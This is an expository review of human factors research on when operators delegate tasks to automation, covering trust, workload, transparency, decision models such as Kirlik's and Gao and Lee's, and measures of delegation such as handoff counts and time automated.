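# How operators decide whether to delegate tasks to automation, and how workload and transparency affect the choice

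## What it means to hand a task to automation

Delegation to automation, or task shedding, means handing a whole task to a machine, which then decides or acts in the operator's place. Pilots delegate when they engage an autopilot, and programmers delegate when they give a software agent a bug to fix and turn to something else. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how well people and equipment work together, study when operators delegate and when they should. Much of their work concerns how this choice is affected by how busy the operator is and how much the automation shows about how it works. They use the word "automation" broadly. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define it as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes, which covers an autopilot, an alarm and a program that recommends a route.

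In *The Effects of Automation Transparency and Reliability on Task Shedding*, Lehman (2019) gave students two tasks at once and let them delegate one to an automated aid. On one computer, students used a joystick throughout the experiment to steer a randomly drifting marker back into a target box, as a stand-in for flying an aircraft. On a second computer, an image of terrain appeared for fifteen seconds, and they had to decide whether it contained a tank. The aid displayed its own judgement of every image. Students could press Tank Present or Tank Absent to answer for that image themselves, whether or not they agreed with the aid. They could also press Delegate Task, which made the aid's judgement the answer for that image and all those left in the block of five. The search returned to the student at the start of the next block. There were twelve blocks, for a total of sixty images.

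### Delegation, compliance and reliance

Suppose one student copies the aid's judgement on all sixty images, pressing the matching tank button each time, and another presses Delegate Task at the first image of every block. Both end up with the same answers, but the first student has agreed with the aid every time without delegating anything. That student has to look over and click sixty times, but can overrule the aid on any image where a tank is plainly visible. The student who delegates clicks twelve times and has the rest of the time for the joystick, but cannot overrule the aid until the next block.

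People can have sensible reasons to copy the aid's answers and never delegate. In this task, delegating saves little more than the glance and click that copying takes, and the person gives up the veto for as many as five images. A person may also think the aid good enough to consult but not to leave alone, or may feel answerable for the result. Delegating also takes time and attention, because the person has to decide to delegate, give the instruction and take the task back. A high rate of agreement with automation is therefore poor evidence that people are willing to delegate to it.

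Compliance means agreeing with a recommendation while keeping the decision. Reliance means leaving the task to the automation, and researchers often measure it as the share of time a task runs automatically. In research on alarms, the terms are narrower. An operator complies by acting when the alarm sounds and relies on it by taking no precautions while it is silent. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) describe that usage and then propose a looser one, in which reliance is high when the operator consults few sources besides the automation. Readers therefore have to check how each study measured reliance.

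Reliance measures the share of time that automation is in use, while the delegation rate measures the share of opportunities to delegate that the operator takes. An autopilot that runs for forty minutes of an hour's flight gives a reliance of two thirds, whether the pilot engaged it once or ten times. The delegation rate means little unless the reader knows what counts as an opportunity, such as each image or each block of five images.

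### Supervision and levels of automation

An operator who has handed over a task usually goes on overseeing it. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, call this role supervisory control. The human sets the initial conditions, watches, and makes occasional adjustments, while a computer runs the moment-to-moment loop of sensing, acting and correcting. They had power plants, aircraft and command centres in mind, but the description also fits today's agents, which are programs that run on large language models and pursue a goal through many steps on their own. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, a review of 133 studies, argue that such agents should still work under human supervision and pass complex or ambiguous decisions to people. Their reasons include accountability in fields such as healthcare and aviation,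 and the trouble agents have with inputs unlike their training data.

Researchers rank degrees of supervision as levels of automation. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes a continuum from the human taking all responsibility to the system deciding everything and acting alone. But a single scale doesn't show which part of the job has moved. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a machine may take over to different extents: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. In the tank search, the aid analyses every image whether or not the student wants it to, so the Delegate Task button hands over only the selection and entry of an answer.

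Models of this kind are useful for describing which work has passed from the operator to automation. It is less clear whether they predict how operators behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to comments by the researcher David Kaber, agreed with him that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems.

People and automation can divide work without a handover. In a car, for example, the driver and the automation can both act on the steering wheel at once. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) contrast this shared control with traded control, where the driver and the automation take turns. Delegation is a form of traded control.

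### Who makes the switch

Automation is adaptable if the operator switches it on and off, and adaptive if it switches itself on and off. Lehman's aid was adaptable because it took over the search only when a student pressed the button. An adaptive version might have tracked the joystick score and taken over whenever the marker strayed too far from the target.

An adaptive system needs a trigger. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* lists five kinds: critical events, the operator's performance, the operator's physiology, a model of the operator's thinking, and some combination of these. It also mentions a borderline case, in which the change happens because the operator or a colleague notices the overload. Some papers call that adaptable rather than adaptive, because the automation did not start the change.

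A handoff is voluntary if the operator decides on it and forced if the system imposes it. Clamann (2003), in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, counts who decides when to invoke automation among the important design decisions for adaptive systems. Some arrangements fall between the two extremes. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, imagines a robot that detects when an operator is overloaded and recommends taking on more of the work, which leaves the handoff voluntary. If the robot detects that the operator is so tired that safety is at risk, it might take control without asking.

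One system can also combine voluntary and imposed handoffs. Lehman's students gave up the search by choice, but got it back at the start of each block whether they wanted it or not. Only a voluntary handoff shows a preference, so experimenters must exclude imposed ones from their counts. During training, for example, Lehman's experimenter told any student who had not yet tried Delegate Task to press it. Students learned how the button worked from those presses, which are not evidence of how often people choose to delegate.

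### Reliability, trust and self-confidence

Reliability is the share of cases in which the automation is right or performs as intended. About half of Lehman's students had an aid that was 60% reliable, the rest had one that was 90% reliable, and all of them learned their aid's reliability beforehand. The question had two possible answers, so the 60% aid was only a little better than random guessing, which would be right half the time.

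Trust is the operator's expectation that the automation will help when the outcome is uncertain. Lee and See treat it as an attitude, strictly separate from behaviour. In their account, beliefs about the automation shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the operator acts on the intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an autopilot and intend to use it but still fly by hand, because there is no time to engage it or engaging it isn't worth the effort. An overloaded operator may also hand a task to automation they hardly trust. The number of tasks delegated therefore doesn't measure trust, even if the two often rise together.

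Lee and See call an operator's trust in automation calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the automation's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Lee and See also use the term "resolution" for how finely trust varies with capability. An operator who trusted a 60% reliable aid about as much as a 90% reliable one would have poor resolution.

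Self-confidence is the operator's belief in their ability to do the task by hand. It matters because operators decide whether to delegate by comparing how well they expect to do the task with how well they expect the automation to do it. An operator who expects the automation to be right nine times in ten has good reason to delegate if they expect to be right only seven times in ten by hand. They have much less reason if they expect to be right every time and have time to do the task.

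Errors in this comparison are usually described in Parasuraman and Riley's terms. Misuse is overreliance on automation, and disuse is the neglect or underuse of it. A third term, abuse, refers to designers and managers automating a function without due regard for its effect on human performance. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit.

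In delegation, misuse is handing over a task that the automation would do worse than the operator, and disuse is keeping one that it would do better. Chen and colleagues instead classify each decision by whether the automation was right on that occasion, so accepting an inaccurate suggestion counts as misuse. By that standard, an operator who always accepts the suggestions of an aid that is right 90% of the time misuses it one time in ten, even if they would have done far worse alone. It seems fairer to compare what the operator and the automation would each achieve over many tasks of the same kind, given what the operator could know at the time.

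### Workload and its measures

Workload is the demand that tasks place on an operator's limited attention and time. Researchers can set it, for instance by making the marker drift faster, ask the operator to rate it, or infer it from the operator's physiological signals. These three can disagree, and "high workload" in a paper may refer to any of them.

The best-known measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that operators fill in after the task. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, and the researcher combines the six ratings into a score. The timing is a drawback for studying delegation, because an operator who was overloaded for five minutes, delegated, and then had an easy ten minutes may give the same rating as one who was moderately busy throughout. Researchers can avoid this by collecting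 ratings during the task, perhaps by having the operator press a key from 1 to 5 every minute or two, but each rating briefly interrupts the operator.

Secondary-task performance is a less direct measure of workload. The operator does a second task, such as responding to tones, with whatever capacity the main task leaves over, and slow or missed responses suggest that little was left. The term can be confusing because in a delegation experiment, the secondary task may be the one the operator can hand to the automation. In Lehman's experiment, that was the tank search, and the primary task was the joystick task. Lehman scored the joystick task by the root-mean-square distance of the marker from the target (the square root of the average squared distance), which gives large misses extra weight.

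Physiological signs of workload include heart rate and its variability, pupil size, and the electrical activity of the brain. They can be recorded continuously without interrupting the operator, which makes them attractive as triggers for adaptive automation. But pupil size also changes with light, and heart rate with exertion or fright, so a change in the signal does not always indicate a change in workload.

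### Transparency

Transparency is how much the automation shows of its state, reasoning, uncertainty and expected results. Two schemes for describing it dominate the literature.

Chen and colleagues developed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model for the US Army Research Laboratory. They based it on an older theory that people keep track of a changing situation by perceiving its elements, understanding what these mean together, and projecting what will happen next. The SAT model sorts information about the automation into three similar levels. Level 1 covers its current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints on them. Level 3 covers the projected outcome, including the likelihood of success and the uncertainty of the projection.

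In a convoy experiment that Bhaskara describes, the plainest display (Level 1) only recommended a change of route. A fuller display (Level 2) added the reason, dense fog in the area. A Level 3 display might also give the expected arrival time on each route and the chance that the estimate is wrong.

Operators do not have to go through the numbered levels in order. Chen and colleagues point out that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome. Trust in a system should fall if a display makes it clear that the system is unreliable, so they do not expect transparency always to raise trust.

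Lyons separates information about the system and its surroundings from information about the person. The first kind, robot-to-human transparency, covers the system's purpose, its current task and progress, how it analyses data, and the conditions in which it is working. For example, a search-and-rescue robot might warn that its sensors detect signs of life less reliably in mountains. The second kind, robot-of-human transparency, covers which tasks the system treats as the human's and which as its own, and whether it has registered that the human is tired, distressed or overloaded. This second kind does not clearly fit any of the three SAT levels, but an operator deciding whether to delegate might well want to know that the system has detected an overload and is about to step in.

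Lehman worked from Lyons's scheme and varied only how much of its analysis the aid showed. With no transparency, students saw only the judgement. With low transparency they also saw one analysis and one reason, for example that traffic patterns resembled hostile movements, and with high transparency they saw two of each. In SAT terms, the judgement belongs to Level 1 and the reasons to Level 2. But every student had heard the aid's past reliability before starting, which is Level 3 information by Bhaskara's account of the SAT model. Students in the no-transparency condition therefore lacked reasons but still had Level 1 and Level 3 information.

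The same transparency label can also mean different things in different experiments. When Bhaskara sorted earlier experiments into low, medium and high transparency, moving from medium to high added predicted outcomes in some, uncertainty in another, and the time a report arrived in a third. A result about "high transparency" therefore applies only to displays that show the same kind of information.

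## Theories of when an operator should and will delegate

Normative theories of delegation set out when an operator should hand over a task, while descriptive theories predict when operators will. The two can differ because operators misjudge the automation or themselves. They can also seem to differ when an operator has good reasons that the designers overlooked.

### The cost-benefit rule

An operator should delegate a task when the expected gain in performance, plus the value of the attention freed, outweighs the time and effort needed to hand it over and monitor the automation. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) describes a similar analysis by Sheridan and Parasuraman, who compared expected values to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures.

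The expected gain in performance is how much better the automation would do the task than the operator, multiplied by the value of a good result. The value of the attention freed is what the operator can achieve with it on other tasks, such as steering more accurately while an aid searches for tanks. Handover effort is the time and attention needed to hand the task over and take it back. Monitoring effort is the attention spent checking the automation while it works.

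Monitoring automation can take more attention than doing part of the task by hand. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, had twelve pilots fly a simulator while watching a set of lights and gauges and attacking targets on the ground. In one condition the computer found, identified and fired at each target, and in another it left the firing to the pilot. Hancock told the pilots to keep watching the automated targeting and to expect a question about how many targets it had destroyed. He expected full automation to leave them with more attention for their other tasks, but they responded to the lights and gauges faster when they fired the weapon themselves. The pilots did not choose the level of automation, so the experiment is evidence about the attention that monitoring takes, not about willingness to delegate.

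For example, suppose a correct answer is worth 10 points, the operator is right 80% of the time and the automation 90%. Delegating gains 10 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 1.0 points from better accuracy. But if handover subtracts 0.5 points, monitoring subtracts 0.8, and the operator has no other use for the freed attention, delegating loses 0.3 points overall, even though the automation is better at the task. The table shows what happens as the operator gets busier.

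| Situation | Gain in performance | Handover | Monitoring | Reading an explanation | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low workload, operator 80% accurate | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.3 |
| High workload, operator 65% accurate | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | +1.2 |
| High workload, which also makes handover harder | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | +0.2 |
| The same, with an explanation to read first | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

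A higher workload increases the benefit of delegating, because it makes the operator less accurate and usually makes the freed attention more valuable. But a busy operator also has the least time to set up the automation. Whether overloaded operators should delegate more therefore depends on how much time and effort the handover takes at that moment, and a designer who wants them to delegate under pressure has to keep the handover quick and easy.

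The last row applies to an operator who must read the explanation before delegating but can skip it by keeping the task. If operators read the explanation either way, the 0.4 applies to both options, and delegating is still better by 0.2.

Reading an explanation can be worthwhile if it changes the operator's choice often enough. Suppose it shows that the automation is 60% accurate on one task in five and 97.5% accurate on the rest, for an average of 90%. When workload is high and handover takes a lot of effort, the operator gains 0.95 points by delegating each high-accuracy task and loses 2.8 by delegating each low-accuracy one. Delegating only the high-accuracy tasks gains an average of 0.76 points across all tasks, or 0.36 after subtracting the effort of reading the explanation, compared with 0.2 for delegating everything without reading it. An explanation that never changes the choice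 is worth reading only if it saves at least as much effort in monitoring as it takes to read.

The size of the task also affects whether delegating is worthwhile. In the low-workload example, if the operator could hand over five such tasks with a single instruction, the 0.5 points for handover would be subtracted only once. The operator would gain 5.0 points and lose 4.5, including 4.0 for monitoring, so delegating would become worthwhile.

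### Why an aid can rightly go unused

A computer multiplies far faster than a person, but writing a program to multiply 28 by 34 takes longer than multiplying them by hand. Kirlik (1991) uses this example in *Acquisition and Production of Skilled Behavior in Dynamic Decision-Making Tasks* to introduce a puzzle from a helicopter simulation. Operators flew a scout helicopter over partly forested country, searching for cargo and enemy craft. They also commanded four friendly helicopters by typing instructions into a text editor. An autopilot could fly the scout, but at no more than 75% of its top manual speed and with higher fuel use. If the operator typed without engaging the autopilot, the scout coasted to a stop.

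The designers expected operators working alone to engage the autopilot before each typing session and take back control afterwards. None of the five did. Two used the autopilot almost all the time and one almost never. The other two used both modes, but were no more likely to use the autopilot while typing than at other times.

The operator needed 5 to 10 seconds to engage the autopilot by marking a destination on a map and pressing a button. The typing sessions lasted only 5 to 15 seconds, and some were emergencies in which any delay raised the chance of losing a friendly helicopter.

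Kirlik modelled the choice as a Markov decision process, in which a system moves between states at random times and rewards depend on the state and the action chosen in it. The model has four states, one for each combination of flying mode (manual or autopilot) and whether there is typing to do. The operator earns 1 point per second on autopilot and *m* points per second flying manually, except that manual flight earns nothing while the operator types. Engaging the autopilot takes *t* seconds, and the operator loses *p* points for each of those seconds if typing is waiting. Kirlik assumed that typing sessions lasted 10 seconds on average, that 40 seconds passed between them, and that disengaging the autopilot took 1 second.

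Averaging over a typical cycle gives the long-run earnings per second of the three main policies:

- Always use the autopilot: 1
- Always fly by hand: 40*m* / 50, or 0.8*m*
- Use the autopilot only while typing: (40*m* + 10 − *pt*) / (51 + *t*)

An operator who earns 1.4 points per second while flying the scout by hand averages 1.12 without the autopilot, because the scout stands still for the fifth of the time spent typing. If delaying the typing carries no penalty and the autopilot takes one second to engage, using it only while typing raises the average to 1.27. But if each second of delay loses 5 points and engagement takes eight seconds, roughly the mean in the experiment, the same approach averages only 0.44, and the operator does far better to ignore the autopilot and let the scout stop.

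With a delay penalty of 5 points, the designers' policy can be best only if engagement takes a second or less. If it takes longer, operators who earn more than 1.25 points per second by hand should fly by hand throughout, and most others should leave the autopilot on. The three operators who kept almost entirely to one mode may therefore have been right. The two who used both may have done so for precise positioning. Informal observations suggested that operators flew by hand when they needed it, because the map cursor was too coarse to mark a spot close to the cargo or the home base.

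Kirlik fitted this explanation to behaviour already observed in five people, and could not measure the penalty for delay. The model describes what operators would do once well adapted to the task, but not how they arrive at a policy. It does predict that if designers cut the engagement time from eight seconds to one, operators who fly well by hand would start using the autopilot while they type. Kirlik published the work in 1993 as *Modeling strategic behavior in human-automation interaction*, and argued in the subtitle that an aid "can (and should) go unused".

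### Trust, self-confidence and cognitive overhead

Operators rarely know the numbers that the rule requires, so they have to rely on their impressions. Lee and Moray proposed that operators compare their trust in the automation with their confidence in their own manual control. They tend to use automatic control when their trust exceeds their self-confidence, and manual control when the reverse is true. Lee's thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, expressed this as a time-series model, which predicts each value in a sequence partly from earlier ones, and tested it on operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant. In the version that Gao and Lee describe, the use of automatic control depends on the difference between trust and self-confidence, the operator's previous use of automatic control, and the operator's individual bias towards one mode.

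Comparing trust with self-confidence covers only the first term of the cost-benefit rule. It leaves out the attention that delegating frees and the burden of handover and monitoring. In the low-workload example, an operator who relied on this comparison and correctly judged the automation more accurate would delegate and lose 0.3 points.

Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, also start from the operator's comparison between the automation and themselves, and consider how that comparison can be wrong. People tend to overrate their own ability, which would make them delegate too little. But they may also expect too much of automation they have not yet used. In one experiment, participants had to say whether a soldier was present in each of 200 photographs, with help from either a computer or an earlier participant. Before starting, they predicted that the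 computer would make about 14 errors and the person about 46. Because the two biases have opposite effects on delegation, the framework does not predict whether delegating too little or too much will be more common overall.

According to *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002), some operators also err before they compare the automated and manual options, because they do not recognise that they have both.

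The framework of Dzindolet and colleagues also covers effort. It predicts that operators will use automation more when they have more tasks, are tired or are bored, because manual work then takes more effort. High stakes should make operators more willing to put in that effort, and so use automation less. As evidence, Dzindolet and colleagues mention interviews in which Gulf War soldiers reported turning off their automated systems.

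The framework differs from the cost-benefit rule on this point. Under that rule, if a correct answer in the low-workload example were worth 20 points, delegating would gain 2.0 points for the same costs of 1.3, so the operator should delegate. Higher stakes make it more important to use whichever is more accurate, the operator or the machine, and that may be the machine. Dzindolet and colleagues also predict that larger rewards would have reduced disuse in their own experiments, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument.

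Parasuraman and Riley define use as the voluntary activation or disengagement of automation. They list trust, mental workload, risk and cognitive overhead among its influences. Cognitive overhead is the mental effort of deciding whether to use an aid and then engaging it, and it can deter people from using an aid that would help them. Dzindolet and colleagues explain that overhead encourages disuse when the operator has the task to begin with, and misuse when the automation does. Parasuraman and Riley based their account on a review of earlier research and gave no equation for combining the influences. They warned that it is difficult to predict whether a given operator will use automation, because the influences interact and people differ widely.

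### Preference that builds up over time

Gao and Lee modelled how operators' trust and self-confidence change with experience. They extended decision field theory, a psychological theory in which a person weighing two options thinks about one possible outcome and then another. Each thought shifts the person's preference, and the person chooses once that preference crosses a threshold. The original theory covers only a single decision, but operators decide repeatedly, and each decision affects what they learn about the automation and themselves. Gao and Lee therefore added beliefs that change with experience.

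In their model, the operator holds one belief about how capable the automation is and another about their own capability. At each step, the model updates these beliefs and then everything that depends on them:

- If the operator can observe the capability: new belief = old belief + (true capability − old belief) / *b*₁
- If the operator cannot observe it: new belief = old belief + (initial belief − old belief) / *b*₀
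- New trust = (1 − *s*) × old trust + *s* × belief about the automation + random noise
- New self-confidence = (1 − *s*) × old self-confidence + *s* × belief about oneself + random noise
- Preference for automation = trust − self-confidence

The operator switches to automatic control when the preference rises above a threshold θ, and to manual control when it falls below −θ. Between these thresholds, the operator stays in the current mode. The transparency of the display is represented by *b*₁, which is 1 if the display conveys the capability perfectly and higher if the display is less clear. The speed at which trust and self-confidence adjust to beliefs is set by *s*.

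Suppose capability runs from 0 to 1, and an operator with full trust in the automation has a steady self-confidence of 0.7. A fault then cuts the automation's capability from 1 to 0.2. Let *s* be 0.5 and the threshold 0.3, and ignore the noise. With a fairly clear display (*b*₁ = 2), trust falls to 0.8, 0.6, 0.45 and then 0.35 over four steps. The operator's preference turns against the automation at the second step, but the operator switches to manual control only at the fourth. With a less clear display (*b*₁ = 10), the operator switches at the fifteenth step. This delay is called inertia, and a more transparent display reduces it whether the automation's capability rises or falls.

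The model also predicts that inertia depends on whether operators can watch the automation while they are not using it. Air traffic controllers can see how well a radar is working even when they don't act on its information, but photocopier users have to run the automatic sorter to find out whether it works. Gao and Lee simulated automation that failed and then recovered. Simulated operators who could watch the automation at all times noticed the recovery and were more likely to start using it again. Those who could see its performance only while using it tended to continue by hand. Gao and Lee suggest that this difference may be why trust recovered quickly after faults in some earlier experiments and slowly in others.

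Gao and Lee tested the model on data from 24 people who had run a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant in four-minute trials. Faults of increasing size affected the automatic control in some trials and the manual control in others. Half of the people heard sounds that reflected the state of the plant, and the rest heard meaningless noise. In the model, Gao and Lee set *b*₁ to 2 for the useful sounds and to 10 for the noise. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how much of each trial operators spent in automatic control.

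Gao and Lee chose several of the model's parameters partly by searching for values that fitted the same data, which makes this a weaker test of the model. They acknowledge that a good fit is not enough and that the model needs testing on other tasks.

The model includes a threshold that keeps simulated operators from acting on mild preferences. In the condition where the model fitted best, removing this threshold reduced the variance explained from 79% to 6%. The simulated operators kept switching back and forth, whereas real operators usually spent a whole trial in one mode. Setting *s* to 1, so that trust followed belief without delay, reduced the variance explained only to 77%. These results are much stronger evidence that the inertia comes from operators not acting on mild preferences than that it comes from slow-moving trust.

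In the S-shaped curve that Gao and Lee fitted to their simulation results, the chance of automatic control rises steeply with preference, which is trust minus self-confidence. The chance is 11% when trust is 0.5 lower than self-confidence, 61% when the two are equal, and 95% when trust is 0.5 higher.

The experiment measured how much operators relied on the automation, not how often they delegated to it. Each trial began in automatic control, so an operator who did nothing for four minutes counted as relying on the automation completely. A model that fits such data may be better at predicting when people take a task back than when they first hand it over.

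### Learning from rewards

Unlike Gao and Lee's model, which takes the capabilities of the automation and the operator as inputs, the model in *Cognitive Modeling of Automation Adaptation in a Time Critical Task* (Morita, Miwa and colleagues, 2020) does the task itself. It uses ACT-R, a general computer simulation of human thinking. ACT-R works through if-then rules, each of which takes 50 milliseconds to apply, and allows further time for movements such as pressing a key.

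Operators had to keep a marker on a winding line that scrolled down the screen. They could steer with the arrow keys or let an automatic controller steer, and they pressed the space bar to switch between the two. Only some steering commands reached the marker. The experimenters set this share at one of five levels from 30% to 70%, separately for manual and automatic steering. Each of 63 people spent 40 seconds on each of the 25 combinations.

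The simulated operator learns by reinforcement, which means that it repeats what has earned rewards. Each rule has a utility *U*, and after a reward *R* the utility changes as follows:

new *U* = old *U* + α × (*R* − old *U*)

If a rule starts with a utility of 5 and the learning rate α is 0.2, a reward of 10 for being on the line raises the rule's utility to 6. A reward of 0 for being off the line then lowers it to 4.8. When several rules apply, the one with the highest utility is most likely to run.

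Morita and colleagues found that the standard form of this learning did not reproduce people's behaviour well, so they made two changes. First, the model added up rewards over time. Pressing keys takes time, so the rules for manual steering ran less often than those for automatic steering and had fewer chances to earn rewards. Second, the model compared trust, represented by the utility of the rule for staying in automatic mode, with self-confidence, represented by the utility of the rule for staying in manual mode. It could switch to a mode only if the utility of the rule for staying in that mode was at least as high as the other.

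They ran four versions of the model: one with neither change, one with each change alone, and one with both. With both changes, the model explained 95% of the variance in the use of automatic steering, up from 46%, and 80% of the variance in the number of switches, up from 43%. Like the participants, the model used automatic steering more when automatic steering worked better and when manual steering worked worse. It also switched more often when both modes worked badly, because each mode then lost utility while in use until the other became preferable.

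But the model still switched more often than people did. It has no equivalent of Gao and Lee's threshold, so even a tiny difference between trust and self-confidence permits a switch. Morita and colleagues suggest that adding emotions such as disappointment might improve the fit. Adding a threshold, or a deliberate step that weighs the time and effort of switching, seems at least as promising, since either would directly reduce the number of switches.

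### Why operators stick with the current mode

Staying in the current mode can be the right choice. In the low-workload example, an operator who has the task loses 0.3 points by delegating it. If the automation already has the task, the handover is done, so leaving the task there gains 1.0 points and loses 0.8 to monitoring, a net gain of 0.2. The operator should therefore stay in the current mode in both cases, and an experimenter cannot conclude that people are biased just because they stay in whichever mode they start in.

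The theories differ on what would make operators switch more readily. In Kirlik's model, the time it takes to engage the automation discourages operators from using it, so a quicker control should help. Gao and Lee's model has no term for engagement time, so a quicker control would have no effect unless it also lowered the threshold for switching. In their model, a clearer display would make operators switch sooner after a change in the automation's performance or their own. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by varying the engagement time and the display independently.

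The theories also disagree about time pressure. In Kirlik's model, stopping to engage the autopilot carries a greater penalty when work is urgent, so operators should stay in their current mode. In decision field theory, people with less time to decide have a lower threshold and act on weaker preferences, so operators should switch more readily. Gao and Lee did not include time limits in their simulations, so they did not test this prediction.

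The models also differ on what happens after an operator gives up on faulty automation and can no longer see how it performs. In Morita and colleagues' model, trust stays the same until the operator uses the automation again, which may never happen if manual control goes well enough. In Gao and Lee's model, the operator's belief drifts back towards its initial level, so an operator who began with a high opinion of the automation may eventually try it again without any new evidence that it works.

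None of these mechanisms readily explains why operators might be more reluctant to leave one mode than the other when switching is equally easy in both directions. *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) reports that operators left automatic control when faults made it impossible, but very few left manual control when it was failing. Gao and Lee's model can reproduce a tendency towards manual control if the operator starts with a low belief in the automation. Operators who judged both modes accurately would show the same tendency if they preferred being in control for its own sake.

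## Ways of measuring delegation

The models of Kirlik, Gao and Lee, and Morita and colleagues predict different measures of delegation, such as the share of time in automatic mode or the number of switches. An operator can score high on one measure and low on another, so a finding that people "delegated more" is hard to interpret without knowing which measure the researchers used. The table lists seven measures.

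| Measure | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation rate | Opportunities taken ÷ all opportunities | How often do people delegate when they can? |
| Share of time automated | Time the task runs automatically ÷ total task time | How much of the work does the automation do? |
| Number of handoffs | Count of voluntary transfers to the automation | How many times do people decide to delegate? |
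| Number of tasks handed off | Sum of the tasks in all handoffs | How much work do people pass on? |
| Time to first handoff | Time from the first opportunity to the first handoff | How soon do people start delegating? |
| Share of people who ever delegate | People with at least one handoff ÷ all people | How widespread is delegating? |
| Share of delegations that were right | Delegated tasks that the automation would do better ÷ all delegated tasks | Do people delegate the right tasks? |

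### Blocks, trials and opportunities

Suppose an experiment has twelve blocks of five trials, as the tank search did, and delegation lasts until the end of the block. Ana delegates once, on the first trial of a block, and Ben delegates once, on the fifth. Carla delegates on the fifth trial of five different blocks.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of handoffs | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Share of blocks with a handoff | 1/12 = 8.3% | 1/12 = 8.3% | 5/12 = 41.7% |
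| Handoffs ÷ trials on which the person could delegate | 1/56 = 1.8% | 1/60 = 1.7% | 5/60 = 8.3% |
| Share of trials automated | 5/60 = 8.3% | 1/60 = 1.7% | 5/60 = 8.3% |

Ana and Ben each decided to delegate once, but the automation did five times as many trials for Ana. The share of trials automated therefore depends on both how often people delegate and how early in a block they do it. The share is also the same for Ana and Carla, although Carla decided to delegate five times. If a new display led people to delegate earlier in the block but no more often, the share would rise, and a researcher could mistake this for greater willingness to delegate.

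The share of blocks with a handoff depends only on how often people delegate, and researchers can report the timing separately, for example as the average trial on which people delegated. They can also divide the number of handoffs by the number of trials, counting only trials on which the person could still delegate. Ana had no decision to make on the four trials after her handoff, so she had 56 opportunities instead of 60. This correction barely changes Ana's rate, but it greatly changes the rate for people who delegate often. Someone who delegated on the first trial of every block would have taken all 12 of their opportunities, a rate of 100%, but dividing by all 60 trials would give only 20%.

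Continuous tasks such as flying have no natural trials, so researchers have to choose a unit for counting decisions to delegate. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 US Army aviators manage four simulated subtasks at once in four trials of about five minutes each. The aviators could switch on automation for any subtask at any time. Counting each trial as one opportunity to delegate each subtask gives 68 opportunities per subtask. Aviators delegated resource management on 59 of them (87%), tracking on 51 (75%), communications on 25 (37%) and system monitoring on 24 (35%). The overall rate of 58% is not close to the rate for any single subtask. This method also treats an aviator who automated tracking for ten seconds the same as one who automated it for the whole trial.

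Effects on delegation can also be hard to detect when the delegation rate is already high. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, a 2026 paper, reports that people delegated more when they believed more strongly that an AI would be correct. The effect was weakest for questions about images, where people already delegated a lot. If people delegate 90% of the time, nothing can raise the rate by more than 10 percentage points. When rates are very low, the problem is that the standard error is large relative to the rate.

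### Time automated and number of handoffs

As in the pasteurisation trials, the share of time automated depends on the mode in which a task starts. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a trivia tournament in which each team of experienced human players had two AI teammates. These could answer certain questions on their own unless the team muted them, and muting lasted for the rest of the game. Delegation was therefore the default, and a team that carefully decided to leave an AI teammate active had the same share of time automated as a team that never thought about muting it.

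Counting handoffs avoids this problem, because each handoff requires an action. But the count depends on how often the task comes back to the operator. Delegating the whole tank search took twelve presses, but one would have been enough if the search had never returned to the student. So researchers can't use the number of handoffs to compare systems that return tasks at different times.

Ranes and colleagues measured delegation, compliance, and reliance separately. They counted an aviator switching on automation unprompted as delegation and switching it on after an on-screen prompt as compliance. They measured reliance as the time that automation was on. Compliance in this study involves more than agreeing with advice, because an aviator who accepts a prompt voluntarily hands over the subtask.

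The type of subtask predicted unprompted handoffs but not prompted ones. Aviators were more likely to accept a prompt to hand off a subtask when they rated their workload higher. Counting all handoffs together could have hidden both results. The difference between the two kinds of handoff may be partly due to timing, because prompts appeared only when an aviator's performance fell below a threshold, while unprompted handoffs could happen at any time.

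### Messages and tasks in a firefighting game

One handoff can contain several tasks. In *Task Handoff Between Humans and Automation*, Brown, Folger and colleagues (2021) counted both handoffs and tasks in an experiment at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. They describe the 20 participants as military officers in one place, and as officers and civilian employees in another. Participants played C3Fire, a computer game in which fire trucks put out a forest fire and water trucks refill them. They moved trucks by clicking on a map, and could type messages asking an "automated agent" to refill trucks.

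The agent was really a member of the research team in the next room. This setup, called a Wizard of Oz study, lets researchers test automation without building it. But a person can understand a loosely worded request that simple software would reject, so handing tasks to real automation might take more effort.

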